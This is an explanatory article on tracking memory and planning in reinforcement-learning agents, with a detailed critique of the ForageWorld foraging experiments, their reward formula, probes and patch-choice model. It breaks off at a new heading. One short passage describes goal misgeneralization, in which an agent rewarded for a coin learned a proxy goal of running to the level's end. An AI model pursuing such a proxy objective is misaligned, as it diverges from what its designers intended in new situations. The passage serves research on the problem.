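# How planning and memory emerge during reinforcement learning in open-ended environments

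## What is being tracked, and why the reward curve is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the method as a framework for making sequential decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences and limited information.

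Agents learn different abilities at different times. An agent may learn to move around long before it learns to remember where it has been, and it may learn to plan ahead even later, or never. Researchers who want to know when an ability appears usually have a reward curve, which plots average reward against the amount of training. The curve is easy to make and is enough for many purposes, but it measures only how much reward an agent gets, and agents can get the same reward in very different ways.

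### The training loop

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is a run of steps from a starting position to an end point, such as one game.

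Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Training usually gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 after 17, so training slightly favors reaching the reward sooner.

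Training alternates between letting the agent play and updating its weights. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, each update changes the weights slightly to make the actions that led to higher returns more probable. After many updates, a network that began by acting almost at random can become a competent player. A model-free agent learns this way without an explicit model of how the environment responds to its actions and without a built-in search procedure.

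During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, which they can test later with the weights frozen. They also repeat the whole run from different random starting points, or seeds. Murphy warns that results in this field vary so much between runs that valid conclusions are hard to draw. The point at which an ability appears in a single run may be due to chance.

### Partial observability and the hidden state

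Many agents see only part of their world at any moment, which is called partial observability. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which an agent that sees a door could be in many different places, each of which may call for a different action. A policy that responds only to the current view has to treat all those places alike, so the agent needs information about what came before to do better.

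The full history grows with every step, so in practice the agent needs a summary of it. Designers can feed in the last few frames, but this fails when the event that matters is older than the oldest frame. A recurrent neural network carries a summary of its own, the hidden state, from one step to the next. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, write the simplest version as

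s_t = σ(θ[o_t, s_{t−1}] + b)

Here o_t is the current observation, s_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, θ and b are weights, and σ is a fixed function that keeps the result within bounds. Ideally the hidden state holds enough information that adding the entire history would not improve a prediction of the return. Training changes θ, which determines what information the hidden state keeps from one step to the next, without anyone specifying what to keep.

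Even an untrained recurrent network has a hidden state, so a hidden state doesn't prove that an agent remembers anything useful. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for often crediting an agent with memory because its architecture includes recurrence, without isolating what the memory contributes.

### Open-ended environments

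An open-ended environment is a large, varied world with many workable strategies rather than a single solution. XLand, which DeepMind presented in 2021, is a historical example. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, builds each task from a simulated 3D world, a game that sets the players' goals, and the policies of the other players. A goal can be as simple as being near a purple cube, or offer a choice between several rewarding situations. Every task is partially observable, and the agent acts on the sequence of first-person views it has had so far.

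In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the tasks also changed as the agents improved, because the system kept generating tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. Average reward means little here, because some tasks can offer far more reward than others and the mix keeps shifting. DeepMind therefore normalised the scores for each task and compared agents across the whole distribution of scores, as well as by the share of tasks in which they earned any reward.

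Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to forage in a simulated landscape. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, they argue more broadly that the field still evaluates agents mainly by reward curves and aggregate scores, which offer limited insight into how an agent solves a structured task.

### Equal reward from different strategies

The same problem arises even with a single task. In an invented example, an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, next to a lamp. The lamp is red if a prize lies at the end of the left arm and green if it lies at the end of the right arm, with equal chances. The lamp goes out of view as soon as the agent moves. The junction is 10 steps away, and each arm is 5 steps long. The prize is worth 1, and the episode ends when the agent takes it or after 30 steps.

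One agent, the rememberer, uses its memory of the lamp's colour and always reaches the prize in 15 steps. Another, the searcher, ignores the lamp and tries the left arm first, then walks back and tries the right if it finds nothing. It needs 15 steps half the time and 25 the other half. Both agents earn exactly 1 per episode, so nobody could tell them apart by their reward.

Suppose a single agent starts as the searcher and becomes the rememberer halfway through training. Discounting favors this change, since with γ = 0.99 the average return is about 0.82 for the searcher and 0.86 for the rememberer. But the plotted reward stays at 1 throughout, so the curve doesn't show that the agent has learned to remember.

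Simple tests would distinguish the searcher from the rememberer. If the experimenter cuts the time limit to 20 steps, the searcher's average reward drops to one half while the rememberer still earns 1. If the experimenter shows the wrong colour, the rememberer walks into the wrong arm and the searcher behaves as before. The reward curve can also rise without any improvement in memory or planning, merely because the agent bumps into fewer walls.

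### Memory use, planning and objective

An agent uses memory when its present behaviour depends on past observations that are no longer in view, as the rememberer's turn at the junction does. Cherepanov and colleagues borrow two terms from psychology, using "declarative memory" for this kind of recall within one episode of one environment and "procedural memory" for skill that an agent carries across episodes or environments.

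They also measure how far back an agent must remember to solve a task. If an event starts at time t_e and lasts for Δt further steps, and the agent needs information from it at time t_r, the gap is ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1. A gap of 1 means that the current observation suffices. The lamp shows only at time 0 and the choice comes at time 10, so ξ = 11, and an agent that sees only its last four frames cannot use the lamp to choose. Shortcuts can invalidate such a test. If the arm with the prize had brighter walls, an agent with no memory could choose the correct arm every time.

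Reward can still be evidence of memory when the comparison controls for other factors well enough. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) points out that return does not separate the quality of an agent's memory from the quality of its policy. It proposes pairing each partially observable task with a twin in which the agent sees the full state, and measuring how much performance the agent loses when it has to infer that state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) also requires an environment in which better memory can improve the score while the experimenter holds other factors, such as network size, constant.

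Planning means choosing actions by forming possible future action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, set three conditions:

1. The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
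3. The plans influence what it does.

Each condition excludes something that could pass for planning. An agent that has learned to turn left after a red lamp responds to a cue and need not consider any future sequence. An agent on a fixed patrol is predictable, and its hidden state may well reveal where it will be in ten steps, but it compares no alternatives. A network could also compute a forecast that has no effect on its choices, perhaps because its designers also trained it to make predictions.

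This definition is looser than the usual one in reinforcement learning, which requires a planning agent to consult an explicit model of the world. MuZero, for example, searches through a learned model before it acts. The usual definition rules out planning in a model-free agent, whatever experiments find inside it. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. They note that definitions in classical AI and neuroscience are also based on action sequences and their outcomes. They exclude "background planning", the use of a model during training to improve a policy.

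The looser definition makes the evidence matter more. Learned rules of thumb can produce behaviour that looks like foresight, so neither good play on a hard puzzle nor improvement with extra time before the first move establishes that an agent meets the second condition.

An agent's objective is what its behaviour is directed at, which may differ from what the reward was meant to encourage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received reward if and only if it collected a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level, which in training nearly always meant collecting the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such a substitute a proxy goal, one that leads to behaviour similar to that of the intended goal in most training situations but radically different in some new ones.

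When the situations that separate the two goals are rare, an agent with the wrong goal loses almost no reward. If the coin lies away from the end in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, which is too little to notice on a reward curve. Testing the agent in a level where the coin has been moved reveals the wrong goal at once.

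### Change within an episode and change across training

The word "learns" covers two processes. The hidden state changes at every time step as the agent takes in new observations, and it typically resets when a new episode begins. The weights change more slowly, through training updates, and persist from one episode to the next.

An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour a great deal. DeepMind's agents in XLand tried different actions in an unfamiliar task until they reached a rewarding state, then stopped. Someone watching a single episode might say that the agent had learned the task, even though its weights had not changed.

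To separate adaptation within an episode from learning across training, Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran their behavioural analyses in new arenas with the weights frozen, so any change during a test happened without further training. To measure change across training, researchers give the same frozen test to a series of checkpoints, and the spacing of those checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a change. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps of experience over the first 50 million. The ability to adapt within an episode itself appears at some point in training, so an early checkpoint may repeat the same mistake for a whole episode where a later one tries something else.

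### Tools for looking past the reward

Researchers track planning and memory in several ways. One is to measure behavioural statistics, such as how far the agent travels or how often it revisits a place.

Probes are simple models that researchers train to predict a quantity, such as the agent's position, from the network's internal activity. Researchers usually check the result by training a second probe on the raw observation. If the second probe does equally well, the first probe's success is not evidence that the network computed the quantity.

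An ablation removes part of the agent or its training, such as the recurrent connections, to see what depends on it. An intervention directly changes the agent's internal activity to see whether its behaviour shifts as predicted.

Geometric measures describe the trained solution itself. The main one, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how complex a solution is from the shape of the loss or regret around it. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that regret fell in sharp steps during training in a small grid world while the LLC rose.

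Probes are the easiest of these tools to overinterpret. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. The searcher in the T-shaped corridor also passes the lamp, and its hidden state may retain a trace of the colour until the junction. If so, a probe would find that trace even though the searcher never acts on it.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues distinguished information that a probe can find from information that a model uses by deleting what the probe had found and measuring how behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read task information from the networks'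 internal state, but removing the directions the probes relied on changed behaviour only slightly, about as much as removing random directions did.

A failed probe is weak evidence too. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the internal activity, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information a linear probe misses may still be present in a nonlinear form.

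*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer in image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing the activity there with activity from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Swaps alone were also not enough, because they showed that a part mattered but not what information it carried.

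An experimenter with access to the rememberer could close most of that gap by combining the two methods. They would find the pattern in the hidden state that a probe classifies as "red", replace it with the pattern for "green", and see whether the agent turns right.

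## ForageWorld: how foraging behaviour changes over training

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained foraging agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape where an agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Many different routines will keep an agent alive for a while. The researchers measured how the agents' behaviour changed over training and report an abrupt shift partway through that is only partly visible in the reward curves.

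### The arena

ForageWorld is a modified version of Craftax, an open-ended survival game that runs on graphics processors. *Craftax* presents the game as an alternative to benchmarks that are too slow without enormous computing resources, such as Minecraft, and benchmarks that are too simple to be a challenge. Its fast rewrite of an older game, Crafter, lets an agent take a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. ForageWorld needs similar speed because each agent trains for 3 billion steps.

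Every arena is a grid of 96 by 96 tiles, and the agent starts at the centre. It sees a window of 9 by 11 tiles around itself, about 1% of the arena, along with its inventory and its health, food, water and energy levels. Food comes from cows, which appear at fixed spots and then wander. Once the agent has eaten the cows in a patch, the patch takes time to refill, so the agent has to go elsewhere and perhaps come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators occasionally appear near the food and chase the agent when they have a line of sight to it.

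Sleep restores energy, but the agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it cannot move while asleep. Starvation, extreme thirst and attacks reduce its health, and it dies when its health reaches zero. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that after each death the agent starts again in a new arena, with food and water in new places. An episode can last 100,000 steps, although even very competent agents usually die sooner. Knowing where the food was in the last arena doesn't help in the next one, so the weights have to carry over something more general, such as a way of searching unfamiliar ground.

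Some needs are much harder to meet than others. In *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, Berg (2025) describes a closely related version of the environment, which he worked on with the same group. His agents choose among 15 actions, including four moves and a "do" action whose effect depends on what is next to the agent. The agent uses "do" to drink at the water's edge or to collect wood from a tree, which it can turn into a sword. A cow takes three blows to kill and may wander off first. Some predators have to be adjacent to attack, while others shoot arrows from up to five tiles away.

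### The agent and its training

The agent is a neural network with about 6.5 million weights. Its core is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the hidden state to overwrite at each step. The hidden state consists of 512 numbers. One part of the network uses these numbers to compute the probability of each action, and another uses them to estimate the future return.

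Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO compares the probability of an action under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data:

ρ_t = π_new(a_t) / π_old(a_t)

It then maximises the average of

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) A_t)

where A_t, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than the network expected. For an action that turned out well, there is nothing more to gain once the ratio passes 1.2. The limit discourages sudden changes of policy within one round of training. A jump on a plot that covers the whole run may therefore be the sum of many small changes.

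Each iteration runs 1,024 copies of the environment in parallel for 64 steps each, yielding 65,536 steps of experience. The algorithm splits this batch into eight parts and goes through all of them four times, updating the weights after each part, for 32 updates in total. The full 3 billion steps take about 45,800 iterations. For performance comparisons, the researchers trained agents with five random seeds.

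Training signals other than reward also influence the weights. PPO's objective includes a small, standard bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The main agent also has an extra output that predicts its position relative to its starting point, trained on the squared error of the prediction. The agent is still model-free, but this training teaches it to keep track of where it is, which matters both for how it explores and for the position probes discussed in the next section.

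### What the reward counts

At every step the agent receives

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

Each level has a maximum of 10. The sign function is +1 when a level is above 5, −1 when it is below 5, and 0 when it is exactly 5. When all four levels are above 5, the reward is 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5. If one drops below 5, its term changes from +1 to −1 and the reward becomes 0.1 × (1 + 3 − 1) = 0.3.

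| Levels below half (the rest above) | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| One | 0.3 |
| Two | 0.1 |
| Three | −0.1 |
| Four | −0.3 |

The researchers describe the formula as giving positive reward only when all four levels are above the threshold, but an agent that is both hungry and thirsty would still earn 0.1 per step. Berg, who gives the same formula, describes "strong negative feedback" when any level falls below half, but the first such drop reduces the reward by only 0.2. He also mentions a large penalty at death that is not in the formula. If the agents trained on this formula, they had less reason to keep all four needs in balance than either description suggests.

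The total also does not show which need the agent is neglecting. A reward of 0.3 could mean that the agent is short of water or that it is short of sleep. Averaging over steps loses more information. An agent with one level below half on every second step averages 0.4, and so does an agent with two levels below half on a quarter of its steps and none on the rest. Summing over a whole episode mixes in survival time as well, so 3,000 steps at 0.5 and 5,000 steps at 0.3 both add up to 1,500.

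Even a perfect forager could not receive a reward of 0.5 indefinitely. It can sleep only when its energy is below half, so its reward has to be lower for a while before each sleep and during the first part of it. A dip in reward can therefore be part of good behaviour.

### Measuring behaviour during training

Several of the measurements that Simmons-Edler and colleagues tracked over training describe movement. They recorded how far the agent got from its starting point, separately for early exploration and later revisits, and how much its orientation varied. They also recorded the error in the agent's prediction of its own position, scaled by the agent's distance from the start.

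Another measure, occupancy entropy, describes how evenly the agent spread its time over the arena. If p_i is the share of time it spent on tile i, the standard formula is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

An agent that never leaves one tile has an occupancy entropy of 0 bits. Dividing its time equally among 16 tiles would give 4 bits, and equal time on all 9,216 tiles would give about 13.2. An agent can travel far from its start and still have low entropy if it walks straight to a distant corner and stays there.

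The rest of the panel covers survival, including the agent's food and water levels, how often it had predators in view, and how many of two tools (a sword and a pickaxe) it made. The food and water levels provide some of the detail missing from the reward, since they can show that an agent drinks well but eats badly.

The researchers also tracked policy entropy, which is high when the agent gives many actions similar probabilities and low when it nearly always has a clear preference. It fell over training as the agent's choices became more definite. They report that the cross-entropy between the agent's actions and a "greedy" choice rose over the same period, and they take this as a further sign of confidence. This is puzzling, because that quantity is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gives to its most likely action. If they used that definition, it should fall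 as confidence grows. The drop in policy entropy is easier to interpret, although an agent can become very consistent in choosing actions that don't help it.

Survival time makes all of these measures harder to interpret. An agent that lives longer has more time to travel, spread out and make tools, so several measures can rise together simply because the agent got better at staying alive. Distance travelled early in an episode is less affected by this than distance travelled later.

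### From "fishing" to long journeys

Early in training, the agents stayed almost still near their starting point for long periods, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "fishing". The reward formula may partly explain this. In Berg's description, all four levels start at 10, so an agent that does nothing collects 0.5 per step until one of them runs low. Some wandering cows may also come within reach of an agent that waits.

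It's less clear that fishing is a strategy. Policy entropy was high at this point, and an agent that picks almost at random from Berg's 15 actions moves on only about a quarter of its steps and often undoes its previous move, so it would also stay near the start for quite a while. It would be better evidence of deliberate waiting if the agents chose to stand still more often than chance would predict, especially with food in view.

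Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that several measures changed abruptly around iteration 20,000. The agents travelled farther, both when they first explored an arena and when they later returned to places they had found. They balanced food against water better and made tools much more often. Their defence against predators also began to improve, but gradually, and they spent most of the remaining training refining such survival skills. The researchers also describe early training as a time of growing exploration, which fits this account most easily if "early" extends to the shift, about 44% of the way through training.

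Although agents made more tools over training, including swords that made them better at fighting, the researchers conclude that they mainly learned to evade predators. Agents trained without the ability to damage predators moved in similar ways and survived about as long. Making a sword may therefore be a sign of a more capable agent without being the reason it survives.

Berg's thesis describes what happens before any such shift. In the first 10,000 iterations, his agents learned to sleep, then to drink, then to eat, in the same order across the network designs he compared. He attributes this order to difficulty. Sleeping takes a single action and is rewarded quickly, drinking requires the agent to recognise water and stand next to it, and eating requires it to catch a cow and hit it three times. The agents learned to collect stone and defeat zombies later.

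He also found that learning just one of these skills barely raised the return, because an agent that can eat but not drink still dies of thirst. The return began to rise consistently only once agents had all the basic skills, so using that rise to date when they learned to eat would give too late a date. His agents had a smaller view, 7 by 9 tiles, and a different kind of recurrent network, so his timings aren't directly comparable with the shift at iteration 20,000. Still, they suggest that the shift was a change in how agents with basic skills ranged over the arena.

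### A narrower view

The timing of long-range exploration also depends on what the agent can see. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a variant that could see only the rows of tiles ahead, so it had to turn to look around, as many animals do. This agent began long-range exploration earlier in training than the standard agent and often searched small areas more densely.

Its reward also rose faster at first. The researchers suggest that a smaller view gives the network less input to make sense of. An agent with no view behind it may also gain more from moving around, and so discover the benefits of travel sooner. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the variant changed both the amount of input and the need to look around. The researchers say that final performance doesn't reveal major differences in behaviour between the two kinds of agent. But their behavioural measurements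 of the front-facing agents cover only early and mid training, so how those agents behave at the end is unknown.

### How a trained agent forages

A trained agent placed in a new arena with its weights frozen first explores in loops from its starting point. Each loop heads in a new direction, and the loops grow until they cover most of the arena. The agent then goes directly to food patches it has already found, though it still discovers new patches and shortcuts along the way.

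*ForageWorld*, an earlier conference abstract on the project (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025), reports that the agent travelled directly between patches it had not seen for hundreds of steps. These trips look like memory use. The next section covers more direct tests, including a statistical model of which patch the agent picks.

Expert agents ate less than they could have, about once every 95 steps. They drank on about 3% of steps and slept on about 26%. The reward gives no incentive to eat more, because it is the same at a food level of 6 as at a level of 10.

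Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not expect such structured exploration, because they had given the agents no incentive to explore beyond what survival required. The bonus for varied actions is technically an incentive, but it rewards unpredictability at each step rather than reaching new areas, so it is a poor explanation for long, orderly loops.

The position-prediction objective is a better candidate. Badman and colleagues found that agents trained to track their position explored more of the environment than those that weren't, and Berg found that they ranged farther from the start. But in a later study, Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that removing the objective had little effect on how the agents moved. The earlier agents had a different recurrent network and a smaller view, which might account for the disagreement. For now, it is hard to say how much of the looping comes from the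 demands of survival alone.

### Sorting movement into states

The researchers used bayesmove, a software package for analysing animal tracks, to describe these patterns rather than judge them by eye. They gave it the agent's step sizes and turning angles over a moving window of seven steps. It grouped similar stretches of movement into three states, which the researchers interpret as short-range, mid-range and long-range movement.

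The software did not receive labels such as "eating" or "fleeing", so the researchers could check afterwards what else was happening in each state. Short-range movement occurred mostly near food and often coincided with eating. Mid-range movement often occurred when predators were present, which suggests evasion or scanning for danger.

They then used conditional inference trees to find what predicts a switch from one state to another. These trees repeatedly split the data on whichever variable is most closely associated with the outcome. The main predictors included food level, uncertainty about position, the presence of predators and the number of cows nearby. However, the importance scores don't show the direction of an effect. For example, they show that food level helps to predict a switch, but not whether a hungry agent moves in longer or shorter stretches.

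The three states are a useful description, but they don't show that the network contains three separate modes. Any agent that slows down to catch cows and speeds up between patches would produce something similar. Distinguishing exploring from revisiting requires a record of where the agent has been as well as its step sizes and turns, because a long straight walk may lead to a remembered patch or into unknown territory.

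### The comparison with ants and bees

The loops resemble the search paths of some insects. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare them with the track of a desert ant that Wehner and Srinivasan published in 1981. After being displaced from its nest, the ant searched in loops that grew wider over time. They also show bees' first three flights from the nest, which Osborne and colleagues recorded. These loops also point in different directions and grow larger. The researchers compare the later switch to direct revisits with similar behaviour in mice exploring a maze.

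The insect comparison is qualitative, based on how the paths look. The researchers do not measure how closely the paths match or test whether a simpler searcher would produce similar paths. They suggest that uncertainty, a limited view and the need to survive may lead quite different systems to similar search patterns. That seems plausible, because a searcher that can easily get lost benefits from repeatedly returning to a place it knows.

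Unlike an ant returning to its nest, though, the agent has nothing waiting for it at its starting point in the centre of the arena. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that it returns there to reorient itself. This would fit with the position objective, which uses that point as the origin. But the agent earns no reward for predicting its position well, so the trips back would be useful only if a better sense of position helped it to find food or avoid danger.

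### How abrupt was the shift, and did pruning cause it?

The researchers logged their measurements every 2,048 iterations. At 65,536 steps per iteration, that is one log every 134 million steps, or about 22 over the whole run. If the logs fell on multiples of 2,048, the two on either side of iteration 20,000 came at 18,432 and 20,480, or 1.21 and 1.34 billion steps. Between those two logs, the algorithm updated the weights more than 65,000 times. A sudden change and a steady one spread over that interval would look the same on the plot, so "abrupt" can only mean fast compared with the rest of training.

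Simmons-Edler and colleagues also scheduled pruning for the same point in training. To make some of their networks as sparse as a brain, they set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero until about 90% were gone. Their table of settings for the baseline agent lists the pruning step as 20,000. Removing most of a recurrent network's weights could well change how an agent behaves, but the logs are too far apart to show whether the shift began before or after pruning.

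It is unclear whether the agents in the behavioural panel were pruned. The researchers trained both pruned and unpruned agents and, when presenting the panel, do not say which it shows. The table lists pruning among the baseline settings, which suggests that these agents were pruned, but it may not be an exact record of every run, since it gives a learning rate of 0.0002 and the accompanying text gives 0.00025. Berg's terminology doesn't resolve this either, because he describes pruning after 20,000 iterations as optional but calls the pruned agent the "baseline" when he tests further designs.

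Pruning may not have been the cause. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say they chose iteration 20,000 because the baseline agent was performing reasonably by then but still improving. The two may therefore have coincided because the researchers scheduled pruning for a time when they already knew the agents were becoming competent. They also report that pruning left performance and behaviour substantially unchanged, but their evidence is a comparison of training performance, and agents that earn similar rewards can behave differently.

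The front-facing agents took up long-range exploration sooner. If they did so before iteration 20,000, pruning could not have triggered their shift, but the researchers don't report the exact iteration. A more direct test of pruning's role would be to plot the same panel for agents that were never pruned, or to prune at iteration 10,000 and see whether the shift also comes earlier.

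## ForageWorld: testing the agents for memory and planning

A trained ForageWorld agent can walk straight to a food patch it has not seen for hundreds of steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take such trips as a sign of memory and argue that the agents also plan. They base these claims on an ablation, a statistical model of which patches the agents return to, and probes of the hidden state. The evidence is good for memory but much weaker for planning.

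### Removing the recurrence

In the most direct test of memory, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents with a feedforward network instead of the 512-unit recurrent core, so the agents carried nothing over from one step to the next. Average performance over five seeds fell sharply. These agents often got stuck in small loops, covered little of the arena and died much sooner.

One would expect an agent that responds only to its current observation to move in loops. If it leaves an empty patch and comes to open grass, it can't tell which way it came from, so it may well turn back. When it reaches a view it has seen before, with similar food, water and energy levels, it will tend to do what it did last time.

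The drop in performance alone would be weaker evidence, because shrinking the recurrent network to 64 units also hurt performance badly. An agent that performs poorly may lack capacity rather than memory. The loops make a lack of memory the better explanation, although the researchers show only one path as an example.

The ablation doesn't show what the agents remember or for how long. An agent could avoid turning back by remembering only its last few steps, but it would need to remember much more to return to a distant patch. An experimenter could distinguish short-term from longer-term memory by wiping a trained agent's hidden state every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. If the agent still returned to distant patches with a wipe every 100 steps, it could not be relying on memories older than that to do so.

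### Which patches the agents return to

The researchers use the patch-choice model to test whether a patch's history helps predict whether an agent will return to it. Berg, who used the same method on his closely related agents, defines a patch as a place where the agent has eaten or drunk several times. The agents never receive a list of patches, so the researchers reconstruct the patches from the logs.

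Simmons-Edler and colleagues placed each choice 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch. They then fitted a logistic regression to data from five agents:

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₇x₇ + (a term for each agent)

Here μ is the probability that a patch is the chosen one, each x is a feature of its history, and each β measures how strongly that feature shifts the odds. The researchers describe the data as 7,978 revisitation decisions, but the fit statistics they report are only possible if almost exactly half of the 7,978 rows are patches that the agent did not choose. The data therefore seem to contain about 4,000 choices.

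The size of a coefficient is hard to interpret without its units. A coefficient of −0.60 would be enormous per time step but could be modest per thousand steps. The researchers do not state the scaling, but they probably standardized the features, so that one unit is one standard deviation. Berg labels the coefficients in his version as standardized. The reported standard errors are also consistent with this. With this many rows, split evenly, a standardized feature should have a standard error of at least 0.022, and the reported ones range from about 0.025 to 0.032.

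On that reading, the coefficients translate into odds as follows.

| Feature of the patch's history | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last visit | −0.60 | 0.55 |
| Cows seen there | +0.53 | 1.70 |
| Error in predicted position there | +0.09 | 1.10 |
| Predators met there | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Eating there | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 | 0.94 |
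| Drinking there | +0.01 | 1.01 |

A patch with a 50% chance of being chosen would have about a 35% chance if the agent had last visited it one standard deviation earlier, because the odds would fall from 1 to e^(−0.60) ≈ 0.55. From the same 50%, one standard deviation more cows would raise the chance to 63%, while one standard deviation more predators would lower it only to about 48%.

The researchers write in the figure caption that agents mildly prefer patches where they stayed longer, but the coefficient for time spent at a patch is negative, which means the opposite. Berg did find a preference for longer stays in his agents. The effect in the later data is small, with a 95% interval from −0.121 to −0.006, and relying on either sign would be unwise. The standard errors also assume that the rows are independent, although many come from the same episodes and patches, so the true uncertainty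 is probably larger.

The model as a whole predicts choices only weakly and leaves out most of what determines them. Its pseudo R², which measures how much the features improve the fit, is about 0.12. This version of the measure has a maximum of 0.75 for evenly split data. The model gives the actual outcome a typical probability of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss.

### Could an agent without memory produce the same pattern?

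Distance is one of the missing factors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list proximity among the reasons agents revisit a patch, but their table of coefficients has no distance term. An agent that left a patch recently is usually still near it, so a preference for recent patches could be largely a preference for close ones, which even an agent wandering aimlessly would show. Berg included distance in his model and found that his agents favoured both close patches and recently visited ones. Distance is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, at least in his agents.

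Defining a choice by a later meal also excludes visits in which the agent wanders into an empty patch and leaves hungry. Patches with many cows will therefore look popular, and patches the agent has eaten bare will look unpopular, even if the agent remembers neither. Berg interprets the negative effect of eating as an understanding of depletion, but the way the analysis counts visits could also produce this negative effect.

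Fifty steps may also be too short a lead time. Unless the researchers excluded such cases, an agent that eats twice in one patch within 50 steps was already there when it supposedly chose the patch. Including these cases would again favour recently visited patches.

A good control would be to fit the same model to simulated agents that have no memory but move at similar speeds and eat whatever they come across. If those agents showed the same coefficients, the pattern would be weak evidence of memory. If the effects of recency and cows were much stronger in the real agents, there would be much better evidence that they remember patch histories. The researchers already had agents without recurrence, although these agents' short lives would leave fewer revisits to analyse.

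The patch-choice model is weaker evidence for memory than the ablation. The agents' direct trips to patches long out of view are probably more convincing than the model's coefficients, because an agent without memory seems unlikely to make such trips regularly.

### Reading past and future positions

The probes test whether the hidden state contains information about where the agent has been and where it will be. The researchers recorded the hidden state and the agent's position at every step. For each time offset Δ, such as 50 steps ahead or 20 steps back, they fitted a separate linear probe:

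ŷ_{t+Δ} = A h_t + b

Here h_t is the 512-number hidden state, and the output ŷ is the agent's predicted displacement from its starting point, east–west and north–south, at time t + Δ. Each probe therefore has 2 × 512 weights and 2 constants, or 1,026 numbers to fit.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Some of the 512 units stay inactive for a whole episode, so without the penalty the fit could give them arbitrary weights.

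They trained each probe on the first 75% of the steps in an episode and tested it on the last 25%, pooling several episodes. Splitting the steps at random would have made the test far too easy, because almost every test step would have a near-copy among the training steps. The agent moves at most one tile per step, and its hidden state tends to change gradually. The chronological split removes most of these near-copies, but consecutive test steps still resemble each other, so thousands of them amount to far fewer independent tests.

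The researchers compared each probe's error with a baseline, the agent's average displacement. Berg explains that an error of zero would mean perfect knowledge of position, and an error as large as this baseline would mean "complete spatial ignorance".

By that standard, the probes could read the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. A single probe also worked across many arenas, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute to the grid's fixed size and orientation, which give the network a stable frame of reference. The probe therefore reads something more like a compass and an odometer than a map of a particular arena. The result shows that the network tracks the agent's own location, but not that it stores the locations of food.

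The probes became more accurate over training. The researchers limited the comparison across checkpoints to steps 1,000 to 6,000 of each arena because agents at 10,000 iterations did not live long enough to provide more data, which widened the error bars. The comparison includes too few checkpoints to show when the position code emerged, or whether it emerged with the shift in behaviour around iteration 20,000. Agents also travelled farther later in training, so the probes were predicting different kinds of movement at different checkpoints.

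Probes for egocentric coordinates, which describe a place relative to the agent rather than to its starting point, did no better than chance even late in training. The researchers suggest that the network's tendency to encode positions relative to the starting point may explain why agents keep going back there.

### The position code came from an added objective

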